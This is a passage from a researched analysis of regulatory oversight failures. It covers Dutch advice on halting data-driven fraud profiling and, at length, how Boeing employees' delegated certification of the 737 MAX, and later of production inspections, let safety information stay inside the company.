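The 2024 committee warned that the scandal "could happen again tomorrow" because the patterns that caused it were still there. It recommended a system that distinguishes mistakes from fraud and considers people's circumstances, and it urged politicians to abolish the benefits system. The government has meanwhile continued to look at automated selection. *Advies over geautomatiseerde selectietechniek* (2024), by the government's lawyers, Pels Rijcken, answers questions from the finance ministry about software that decides which tax returns and benefit applications need a manual check.

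The strongest official advice against the practice came in May 2026, in *Principes voor profilering* (2026) by the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a state commission on discrimination that the government set up partly because of the scandal. The commission advises public bodies to stop their current and planned data-driven profiling, which it defines as selecting and categorising people by characteristics or behaviour derived from data. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) describes this as a temporary halt until safeguards are in place. The report's advice is firmer, though it sets out what a public body would have to prove before it could start profiling again.

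The commission's case is partly about discrimination. It cites DUO, the student finance agency, which was more likely to check students with a migration background for misuse of grants meant for students living away from home. DUO apologised in 2024. The commission also worries about people whom several agencies select in turn. Each agency might judge its own profile proportionate, even though the same person gets a home visit from one, a letter from another and a delayed payment from a third.

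The commission also doubts that profiling works as well as its supporters claim. Agencies often justify it as efficient but seldom publish evidence, especially comparisons with random checks. Profiling could even reduce compliance, because people outside the profile may expect fewer checks and take more risks. It therefore recommends checking people at random or checking everyone.

*Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, a draft law proposed by the members of parliament Six Dijkstra and Kathmann, is a less drastic solution. It would require qualitative and quantitative tests of the algorithms that public bodies use for risk profiling. They argue that profiling can make social provision more effective and affordable. Tests of this kind led Amsterdam to drop its model, but Rotterdam never ran the bias test it had. Somebody outside the agencies would therefore have to enforce the law.

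The commission's evidence that profiling is inefficient is also weaker than its wording suggests. A lack of published proof does not show that profiling fails, and Rotterdam's model did perform better than random selection. Checking everyone is practical only if each check is small. An agency could ask every household for one document, but it could not visit 583,000 homes.

Random selection would have removed the bias in which Dutch parents were investigated in 2014, but anyone with €200 unpaid would still have received a demand for the whole year's benefit. An agency that adopts the commission's advice still needs a proportionate rule for handling the mistakes its checks find.

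If the government does continue with profiling, the commission wants agencies to show beforehand that each use is necessary and proportionate and does not discriminate, directly or indirectly. It wants a central supervisor, independent of the agencies, to test this and to watch for people affected by several profiles at once. The supervisor would need to know which profiles exist, but registration in the government's public register of algorithms is often voluntary, and agencies classify their own systems. In 2025 the research organisation Algorithm Audit found that agencies had rated only 13 of 370 systems as high-risk, and it disputed how they had reached that figure.

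People who suspect that a profile has singled them out can complain to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights about discrimination by a public body only if the complaint concerns race and social security. Otherwise they have to go to an administrative court, which many cannot afford. In March 2026 the interior minister announced that the government would start work on a law to extend the institute's remit.

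## How Boeing's own employees certified the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an aircraft design is safe enough to fly. As a matter of policy, it relies on the companies it regulates to do some of the certification work. Boeing employees did most of this work for the 737 MAX on the agency's behalf. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

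### Why the FAA delegates

A manufacturer cannot sell a new aircraft model in the United States until the FAA issues a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets federal safety standards. The manufacturer must show through analyses, inspections and tests that the design complies, and the FAA must find that it does. A manufacturer that changes an existing model can apply to amend the old certificate, and the FAA then reviews mainly the changes and the areas they affect. Boeing did this for the MAX, the twelfth variation of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967.

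The law lets the FAA delegate much of this work to a company's own employees, who make safety findings on the regulator's behalf. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do it too. A company's engineers usually know its products better than an official can, and the FAA does not have the staff to check every part of every design.

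The FAA used to appoint individual engineers to act for it, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which took full effect in 2009. Under ODA the agency authorizes a company, and an experienced company such as Boeing chooses and manages the employees who act for the FAA. Boeing pays these authorized representatives, and they report to Boeing managers. They also lost most of their direct contact with FAA specialists, because Boeing managers and advisers now passed information on, partly to reduce the number of queries the agency received. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that engineers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. The engineer thought this check had gone.

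The FAA meant to delegate well-understood or low-risk items and to keep anything new or critical to safety for its own staff. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. It had at first kept the safety documents for MCAS, the software involved in both crashes, but later delegated those too. Such a high share was normal for the industry, where four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018.

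The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, six of them senior, to supervise about 1,500 authorized representatives, or more than 60 for each engineer. The engineers also had to do the certification work that the FAA had not delegated to Boeing. Each Boeing programme was assigned two of the office's technical staff, some of whom were new and had little experience certifying aircraft.

### MCAS and the two crashes

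The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some flight conditions. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the flight control computer's software. If the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, is too steep, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. When a sensor indicated a steep angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a movable surface at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

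The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight, and it could do so again after the pilots corrected it.

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Denpasar, Indonesia. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board.

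On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. Of the three crews that faced false MCAS activations, only the one with an extra pilot regained control.

Critics also faulted the airlines. Investigators rejected photographs that were supposed to document the Lion Air sensor repair because they showed a different aircraft. Some critics blamed the pilots, although the Lion Air captain had flown 737s for more than 5,100 hours. Better maintenance might have saved the Lion Air flight, but sensors also fail at well-run airlines, so the people who certify an aircraft have to consider what happens when one does.

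### What Boeing knew and the FAA did not

In November 2012, more than four years before the MAX was certified, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an uncommanded MCAS activation. The pilot judged the result "catastrophic", the worst rating in a safety assessment. Boeing's hazard assessment relied on the assumption in FAA guidance that pilots respond within four seconds.

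A single simulator test is weak evidence of how long pilots usually take to respond to a fault. But a test pilot is probably better prepared than an airline crew, so the result was a good reason to test ordinary crews with the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that before certification it had not used simulator tests to evaluate the combination of failures that could trigger MCAS by mistake, or their combined effect on the pilots.

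Boeing recorded the ten-second result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorized representatives knew about it, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. No rule specifically required them to. If each of the four had independently had a 50% chance of reporting it, there would have been about a 94% chance that the FAA heard about it. But all four worked for the same employer under the same rules, so whatever kept one silent probably kept the others silent too.

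In June 2013 Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, emphasising it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep calling it MCAS inside the company and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, a system the 737 already had. An authorized representative who knew the plan and the reason for it agreed, though they could have objected or told the FAA.

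Boeing disputed this account in September 2020, writing that the group had agreed to keep the name MCAS. House staff pointed out that Boeing's letter left out the part of the record about what to tell outsiders, and the record supports their reading. The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but its engineers probably looked less closely because it was described as an addition to a familiar system, which gave them less reason to ask for the full analysis.

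In December 2015 an authorized representative asked whether the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor could affect MCAS, but Boeing delivered the aircraft with MCAS still relying on one sensor.

In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed, so the MAX would meet the FAA's requirements for how an aircraft behaves near a stall. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more components failed. Hours after two senior managers approved the change, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. House staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

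Several people could have questioned the redesign, but each knew only part of the story.

| Who | What they could have done | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's chief project engineer | Refused to approve the redesign | Knew that MCAS would have more power. Did not know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or about the ten-second test |
| Boeing's authorized representatives | Told the FAA | At least four knew about the ten-second test, and some raised concerns about the sensor or repeated activation |
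| FAA office overseeing Boeing | Taken back the work on MCAS | Did not know about the redesign, because Boeing had not updated the certification plans |
| FAA group responsible for pilot training | Kept MCAS in the manual and asked for more training | Did not know about the redesign |
| FAA test pilots and their office | Alerted the other FAA offices | Knew about the redesign because it affected their test flights, but did not pass the information on |

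The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, told House investigators that he had relied on the advice of the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him. His signature resembled a nominal review, because he approved the redesign without knowing the facts that made it dangerous. The FAA was also partly to blame for its own ignorance, since its test pilots could have told its training group about the redesign without Boeing's help.

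In June 2016, MCAS worked against a Boeing test pilot who was trying to trim the aircraft by adjusting the stabilizer so that the plane would fly level. An authorized representative then raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, but colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted them. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, but added that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up with the stabilizer badly out of position, which is much like what happened in both crashes. Boeing concluded that there was "no real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments.

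The representative did not tell the FAA about these concerns. Like Sandra Palmen at the Dutch benefits department, the representative found the problem early and raised it with colleagues who could dismiss it. Boeing's procedures let representatives contact the FAA's oversight office only to clarify technical points about an agreed method of showing compliance, so they had no easy way to raise general concerns there.

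The FAA certified the MAX on 8 March 2017. Five months later Boeing complained to its supplier that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the aircraft. The alert was standard equipment, but the software made it work only on aircraft with an optional display. An authorized representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, and Boeing told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the Lion Air crash. By then it had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert.

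The FAA's acting head later said that safety rules had not required the alert, but that every aircraft had to have it working once it was part of the approved design. The alert is therefore the clearest lapse by a representative, because checking that aircraft match their approved design is central to certification. For the simulator result, a representative could at least argue that no rule required disclosure.

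### Why Boeing avoided simulator training

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of Airbus's existing jet. Richard Aboulafia, an industry analyst, said that in 2011 a completely new aircraft would have cost around $10 billion, compared with about $3 billion to put new engines on the 737. Keeping the 737 design also gave Boeing a selling point, because pilots who already flew the 737 might need only a short course on a computer to move to the MAX.

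In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first American customer for the MAX, agreeing to cut the price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 and had an option on 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million, or at least $391 million if Southwest bought them all. The larger amount, for one customer, is about 13% of Aboulafia's estimate of the cost of developing the aircraft.

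Teal told House investigators that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". In 2013 an engineer asked for a synthetic airspeed indicator, already installed on Boeing's 787, which calculates the aircraft's speed independently as a check on the measured value. Managers refused because of the cost and because it might have led to simulator training. In July 2014 Boeing announced that current 737 pilots would not need a simulator course, but the FAA did not provisionally agree until August 2016. It estimated that the computer course would take about two hours, much less than the 16 Boeing had allowed for. In March 2017 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote that the company would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require simulators.

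Airlines can have good reasons to want an aircraft that pilots can learn quickly, and a manufacturer can reasonably aim to build one, but Boeing committed to a limit on pilot training before it knew whether the design would allow it. After that, an engineer who said pilots needed to learn about MCAS also put the Southwest contract at risk.

The schedule added to the pressure. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, which Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, called an "excitement generator". In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one part of its avionics testing to save money. In a Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of the authorized representatives who responded perceived undue pressure, meaning company interference in their work for the FAA, and about 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Teal and Leverkuhn knew about the survey but did not consider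 undue pressure a significant problem. The survey cannot show whether pressure changed any finding on MCAS, but it does show that many representatives doubted they could act independently at the height of the certification work.

### Overruled specialists at the FAA

The House committee also describes two cases in which senior FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, one over a rudder cable on the MAX and the other over lightning protection on the 787. Neither issue played any part in the crashes. The cases alone do not prove that the managers were wrong, because a specialist may give one risk too much weight. But they suggest that taking work back from Boeing would not guarantee that a specialist's view prevailed.

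The FAA commissioned MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to survey its aviation safety staff between October 2019 and February 2020. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56% of respondents thought that external pressure interfered with safety decisions. One FAA employee said of meetings with Boeing, "It feels like we are showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons." In the same branch, 54% thought that the FAA did not delegate certification appropriately, as did 43% across all aviation safety staff.

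Only 1,814 of 7,147 employees (25%) answered. Dissatisfied people may have been more likely to respond, and the crashes were prominent in the news at the time. Still, about 780 employees doubted that the FAA was delegating appropriately, which is roughly 11% of the organisation even if none of the other employees shared that doubt.

The survey also found that 69% of respondents felt comfortable reporting safety concerns, while 49% believed that nobody would address them. Better protection for staff who report concerns would do little for people who feel free to speak but expect nothing to happen. They need managers to respond, and to explain decisions that go against their advice.

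### Did delegation cause the failure?

Democratic staff wrote the House committee's report, and some of its language, such as the accusation of "regulatory capture", is more a judgement than a finding. But the staff drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews, and they quote dated emails and minutes. Although they chose which documents to quote, Boeing has challenged the interpretation of the 2013 minutes without denying that they exist.

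The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel set up by the FAA, reached many of the same conclusions in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Its members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including those of China, Europe and Indonesia (Bellamy, 2019). The panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's certification work properly, and that some of Boeing's representatives faced undue pressure, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

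JATR also faulted Boeing for not adequately briefing regulators about MCAS, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). Reuters quoted the panel's finding that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as "a complete and integrated function" in the documents it submitted. JATR recommended more direct FAA involvement in safety-critical areas and better communication between representatives and the agency, which would make delegation safer without ending it.

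In 2015, before the crashes, the Transportation Department's inspector general warned that the FAA had no comprehensive way to decide how many people it needed to oversee delegated work, and that its inspections often turned up minor problems such as paperwork errors. In June 2020 the inspector general reported that the FAA had not received complete information about how MCAS worked until the review it began in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash.

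The strongest defence of delegation came from the Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, a panel of aviation and safety experts that Elaine Chao, the transportation secretary, set up in April 2019. It published its findings in the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020). Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says* reports that the panel found the FAA had followed its process for the MAX and that neither delegation nor the certification system was broken. FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* reports that the panel also opposed any step that would "systematically dismantle" delegation. The panel attributed much of the safety of American aviation to the existing system.

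The safety record is a serious argument for delegation. From 2010 to 2018, while the FAA was delegating extensively, American airlines had one passenger death. But the record covers all aircraft in service, many of which the FAA certified before ODA began, and it also reflects the work of pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. It cannot show how safely ODA handles a new and poorly understood function such as MCAS.

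The panel asked a wide range of experts whether the MAX would have been safer if Boeing had applied for a new certificate, and they consistently answered no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told a Senate committee that this conclusion was "utterly incorrect", because a new certificate would have required modern safety features. The FAA had let Boeing leave out one such feature, a crew alerting system that helps pilots rank simultaneous alarms. In a 2013 presentation, Boeing employees planned how to persuade the agency that the system's cost would outweigh its benefit. Some experts think the system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

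Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to Chao the next day that the panel's findings fell short, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell to Chao* (2020). Steve Dickson, who headed the FAA, welcomed them, according to AVweb's *Committee Finds Proper Process Followed In MAX Certification*. Dickson's predecessor, Dan Elwell, had gone further in admitting a mistake when he told Congress in May 2019 that Boeing and the FAA should have designated MCAS as critical to safety.

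Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. Boeing added that it did not have to send the FAA the documents containing the ten-second result. It later changed MCAS to use both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly, and in January 2020 it recommended simulator training after all. These changes show that a safer design was possible, although Boeing made them after learning from two crashes.

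House staff and Chao's panel therefore disagreed less about whether Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules than about what their compliance proved. The panel saw it as evidence that the system basically worked, while House staff argued that two crashes of a compliant aircraft model in five months were evidence against the rules. House staff have the better argument, because the silence about the ten-second test broke no specific rule, which is why it was so hard to prevent.

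### Would FAA engineers have found the flaw?

If the FAA had kept the work on MCAS but received the same documents, its engineers would have read about an addition to an existing system, a four-second pilot response and a less powerful version of MCAS than the one Boeing installed. They would not have seen the ten-second result. A careful engineer could have checked all the calculations and still approved them.

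The earlier case of the Boeing 787 supports this view. The FAA grounded the plane in January 2013 after two of its lithium batteries caught fire. The NTSB found that Boeing's safety assessment had left out the most severe effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had reviewed the assessment without noticing the omission. The FAA's review added little because its reviewers started from the same incomplete analysis.

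The FAA also made some of the crucial MAX decisions itself. Its staff agreed to take MCAS out of the manual, approved the computer course and allowed Boeing to omit the alerting system. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing reviewed the certification of MCAS with much more information. Its draft report of February 2019, a month before the second crash, questioned some assumptions about how pilots would respond but found no breach of the regulations and nothing that required corrective action.

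But FAA staff could recognise the danger once they had the evidence. In December 2018 they estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its life, killing more than 2,900 people. JATR's findings suggest that specialists who fully understood MCAS would probably have seen that it could overpower the other flight controls. Both judgements came after at least one crash, so they probably overstate what the same people would have noticed in 2016.

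If the FAA had kept the work, its engineers would have had more chances to ask questions. Boeing's own representative asked about MCAS's single sensor in 2015, before any crash, so an FAA engineer who regularly met the designers might well have asked too. If Boeing had answered that MCAS relied on one sensor, the engineer could have refused to approve the system. A Boeing representative was in a weaker position, because colleagues could settle the question internally.

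Delegation therefore probably contributed by making it easier for information to stay inside Boeing. Taking back responsibility for the MCAS documents would have helped only if the FAA had enough experienced engineers to question them, but its office had 24 engineers for all of Boeing's programmes. House staff argue for a rule requiring manufacturers to disclose test results like the ten-second one. Such a rule would cost much less than replacing 1,500 representatives with officials, and it would have given the FAA a reason to question the four-second assumption, whoever signed the documents.

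## Delegated aircraft certification since the crashes

Boeing employees known as authorized representatives still make safety findings about Boeing aircraft for the FAA. After the crashes, Congress passed a law to protect them. The FAA also took over the final inspection of each new 737 MAX in 2019 and of each new 787 in 2022. On 20 July 2026, it gave both inspections back to Boeing.

### What the 2020 Act changed

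In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which orders the FAA to eliminate or minimise companies' interference with their authorized representatives. Under the FAA's new rules, a company must report allegations of interference to the agency and resolve them promptly. The rules also encourage representatives to talk openly to the FAA. For years, Boeing managers had passed most information between the two. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, a senator said that the Act had put the FAA in charge of these employees but that interference continued.

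The Act also restricts what the FAA can delegate. According to a 2025 letter from Senator Maria Cantwell of the Senate Commerce Committee, the FAA cannot delegate certification work on safety-critical design features until it has verified the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. Under this rule, the FAA would have had to examine Boeing's assumption that pilots respond within four seconds before delegating certification of MCAS. But the rule applies only if someone first recognises a feature as safety-critical, and Boeing had described MCAS as an addition to a familiar system.

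The rules on interference took effect slowly, according to *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General. The FAA issued them in September 2022, and Boeing published its revised procedures in June 2023, two and a half years after the Act. Until then, Boeing took almost six months on average to tell the FAA about an allegation of interference. It now does so within seven days but still leaves out details the FAA needs to judge whether Boeing handled the case properly.

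### Evidence of pressure on representatives

In 2020 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $1.25 million, mainly over events at its South Carolina factory. According to Claims Journal, the FAA alleged that at least four managers had put undue pressure on representatives there by pushing them to inspect an aircraft that was not ready, harassing them to work faster and threatening to replace them. After one manager in the representatives' unit reported the pressure, Boeing allegedly refused to interview that person for a promotion. Boeing said it had investigated the allegations, disclosed them to the FAA and taken corrective action.

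These events took place in 2018 and 2019, so they show what the Act needed to correct but not whether it has worked. The same applies to Boeing's 2016 survey of its representatives, although its 523 responses are enough to show that the problem went well beyond a few managers.

The FAA did its own survey between May and July 2021, after the Act but before the new rules. *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* (Levin) reports that 35% of the employees surveyed raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence. One said that design engineers pressed representatives "all the time". It was unclear how many people the FAA had asked or how representative they were. If it had asked 20 people chosen at random, the true share could plausibly have been from 18% to 57%, or from 29% to 42% if it had asked 200. The survey gave the FAA good reason to investigate, which it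 did, but it can't show a trend since 2016.

An expert panel required by the Act published a much broader study in February 2024, in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The panel interviewed more than 250 Boeing and FAA employees, analysed seven surveys and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. It found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation by moving the management of representatives away from the design engineers and business units, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used for temporary layoffs.

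Some engineers told the panel they had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The panel called this an "on paper" change. Boeing's written procedures also still described the old structure. The company supervisor who influenced an engineer's pay and career helped with the annual audit of that engineer's work for the FAA. An engineer who had blocked a delivery could therefore face a review by someone who had wanted the aircraft to leave on time.

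The panel's evidence is good for showing how pressure could work, because it comes from people at every level and at six Boeing locations. It cannot show how common pressure was, because the panel did not publish how many representatives described it. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more cautious. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

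The inspector general found that Boeing had reported 34 allegations of undue pressure to the FAA, which had closed only 14, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been open for more than 454 days on average. Some of the allegations may have been unfounded, and their number is a poor guide to how much pressure there was. Boeing had over 1,000 representatives, so 34 allegations could mean either that pressure was rare or that few people dared to report it. The delays are better evidence of weak oversight, because a representative who reports a manager may have to keep working with that manager while waiting a year for an answer.

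The clearest case since the new rules led to a $3.1 million fine, which the FAA proposed in September 2025 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The FAA found that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the representative had already concluded that the aircraft did not meet the standards. It also found that Boeing had submitted two aircraft for certificates that neither was fit to receive. Boeing paid the fine in January 2026, but the payment became public only that September, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026). The FAA said the fine was the highest the law allowed. Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that Boeing could easily absorb such fines as a cost of doing business.

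### The missing bolts

Minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon, on 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. Eight people suffered minor injuries. At Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, workers had opened the plug so that others could repair damaged rivets. To open it, they removed the four bolts that held it in place, and nobody put them back. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months before the accident.

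Boeing's procedures should have prevented the door plug blowout. Workers had to record opening a door plug, and that record would have led to a quality inspection once the plug was closed. The work was not properly recorded, so the inspection never took place, according to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*. Investigators still do not know who closed the plug. Michigan Public (2025) reports that even one of the four bolts could have prevented the blowout.

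| Check | What should have happened | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised technicians | Only they open or close a door plug | None was at work when somebody closed it |
| Removal record | Workers record that they have opened the plug | No proper record |
| Quality inspection | An inspector checks the closed plug | No inspection, because there was no record |
| FAA audits | Inspectors find and correct poor record-keeping | The FAA knew of problems with Boeing's records but did not deal with them effectively |
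| Final inspection | An inspector confirms that the aircraft matches its approved design | The aircraft passed without the bolts |

The quality inspection depended on the same workers who had failed to record the job, so it was not an independent safeguard. Even an attentive inspector might never have checked the plug.

The last check matters most for judging what the FAA did later. When Boeing delivered this aircraft, the FAA had been issuing the certificates for all new 737 MAX aircraft itself for almost four years. Its inspectors were not bound by Boeing's delivery schedule, but they evidently could not detect four missing bolts at the end of the line, presumably because other parts covered the bolt locations by then.

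The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. According to Airport Industry News, it also criticised the FAA for not effectively addressing known faults in Boeing's record-keeping and handling of parts, despite repeated signs of trouble.

The inspector general's audit helps explain why the FAA's inspections had so little effect. Between 2021 and 2023 the agency did more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers, although its policy required only 54. But inspectors largely chose what to look at, often in areas they already knew, and rarely came outside the weekday first shift. They had no list of the processes they had already audited. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, so at 100 audits a year, each covering one process, covering them all would take more than 68 years.

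Inspectors also recorded 107 breaches of the rules on inspection and testing at the 737 factory, but classed only three as systemic. Boeing could correct a breach classed as isolated without looking for its cause. One such breach concerned faulty work instructions that Boeing used on every aircraft.

The audit found a similar gap on the 787. Boeing requires a detailed inspection of the first part from a new production process, to prove that the process works. Auditors asked for the records of seven fuselage sections. Only one section had a completed inspection, and it was the only one without reported manufacturing errors. One supplier did not perform the inspection until its 534th section. The responsible FAA manager had not known that the inspections were incomplete.

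### How Boeing got its authority back

FAA managers had already asked their superiors to return the final inspections to Boeing in August 2023, the month the fuselage with the damaged rivets left the supplier's factory. An official said that quality had steadily improved. The inspector general analysed the official's own data and found that the average number of problems per 737 inspection had risen by nearly three between December 2020 and July 2023. More thorough inspectors may explain some of the rise, but the data did not show an improvement. The FAA had done only three inspections of the 787. The managers also did not know about the open investigations of undue pressure. The door plug blew out before senior officials had approved the request.

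The FAA told the inspector general that it had criteria for returning the authority but could not produce them. It then agreed to set specific, measurable criteria by 30 September 2025. In 2022 the FAA had renewed Boeing's whole ODA, which also covers design work, for three years instead of the usual five, and said it would verify improvements in independence and the handling of interference before the next renewal. Cantwell asked in April 2025 whether Boeing had met these conditions. The FAA renewed the ODA in May for another three years.

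On 29 September 2025, a day before the deadline for the criteria, Boeing resumed issuing certificates for some aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors, as the FAA (2025) had announced. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing would again issue all certificates for both models, saying that findings on production quality in the previous eight months had been "comparable" whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. It did not publish the findings or list any criteria in either announcement.

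### What the alternating weeks can show

Alternating weeks was a good way to compare the two teams of inspectors, because both saw aircraft from the same factories at nearly the same time, so a change in production quality would have affected both. If Boeing's representatives had been lax, they should have recorded fewer problems than the FAA. Similar results are evidence that Boeing's final inspections were about as strict as the government's, provided that Boeing could not choose which aircraft went to which team. The FAA also tested the change before making it permanent, which it had not proposed to do in 2023.

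But the comparison is much better at detecting common problems than rare ones. Suppose each team inspected 160 aircraft and 5% had a serious fault. If the FAA's team found every one and Boeing's missed half, the FAA would report eight and Boeing four, a gap that could easily arise by chance. If each aircraft also had ten minor faults and Boeing's team missed half of those, the totals would be 1,600 and 800, an obvious difference. "Comparable" findings may therefore mostly describe the minor faults.

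Two teams can also agree because both miss the same thing. An aircraft with no bolts in its door plug would probably have passed in either team's week, so the FAA's total would have matched Boeing's. The comparison measures whether Boeing's employees are as good as the FAA's at one task. It doesn't measure how many dangerous defects reach that stage or how many neither team can see.

The comparison has almost no bearing on design approval. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches its approved design, so an inspector who carefully checked a new MAX in 2018 would have confirmed that MCAS relied on one sensor, as designed. The Act's limits on delegating approval of safety-critical features and the FAA's willingness to question what Boeing tells it matter far more for design approval.

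The weeks do provide some evidence about pressure. FAA managers had told the inspector general that representatives were most likely to face undue pressure at the final inspection, because it is the last step before delivery, and that nobody could judge Boeing's reforms until its employees were inspecting again. If pressure had badly distorted the representatives' work, they would probably have found less than the FAA. But Boeing and its representatives knew the FAA was comparing them, which gave both a reason to behave well. That reason is weaker now that the FAA's weeks have ended.

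Production is also speeding up. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA's limit on 737 MAX production, imposed after the blowout, has risen from 38 a month to 47. Factory workers reported pressure even at the lower rate. In a May 2024 Boeing survey of about 2,100 manufacturing staff, only 47% responded favourably to a statement that schedule pressure did not lower their team's standards, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024). Some of the other 53% may have been neutral. The staff surveyed were mostly not FAA representatives, but they build the aircraft that the representatives have to approve.

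### Where the inspectors go next

The FAA's best argument for returning certification work to Boeing is that its inspectors can now spend more time on the factory floor, watching critical stages of assembly. The door plug case supports this, because an inspector who saw workers open the plug could have asked for the record, while one at the end of the line had little chance of catching the problem. Closer scrutiny also finds more breaches. After the blowout, about 35 FAA staff spent six weeks at Boeing's 737 factory and its fuselage supplier, giving 48 hours' notice instead of the usual one or two weeks. They alleged 97 breaches by Boeing, or about 16 a week. In the previous three years, the FAA had opened fewer than three cases a week across the whole company, though one case may cover several breaches.

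It is doubtful that the FAA has enough people for this. In March 2026 the department's deputy inspector general, Mitch Behm, told a House hearing that staff shortages made it difficult for the agency to complete all its required safety inspections, and that it sometimes inspected by video when an inspector would normally need to be present, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026). He was describing the FAA as a whole, so the shortage may be less severe at Boeing. But an agency short of inspectors will be tempted to use the time saved by delegation elsewhere, and Boeing would then have its authority back without the extra supervision meant to accompany it.

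*US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* reports that the inspector general has since begun a new audit of how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers. The auditors could ask for the monthly findings from both sets of weeks, broken down by severity, and for the hours inspectors have spent on the factory floor since July. They could also check how long a representative who complains of pressure now waits for an answer.

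## Robodebt and the warnings that did not stop it

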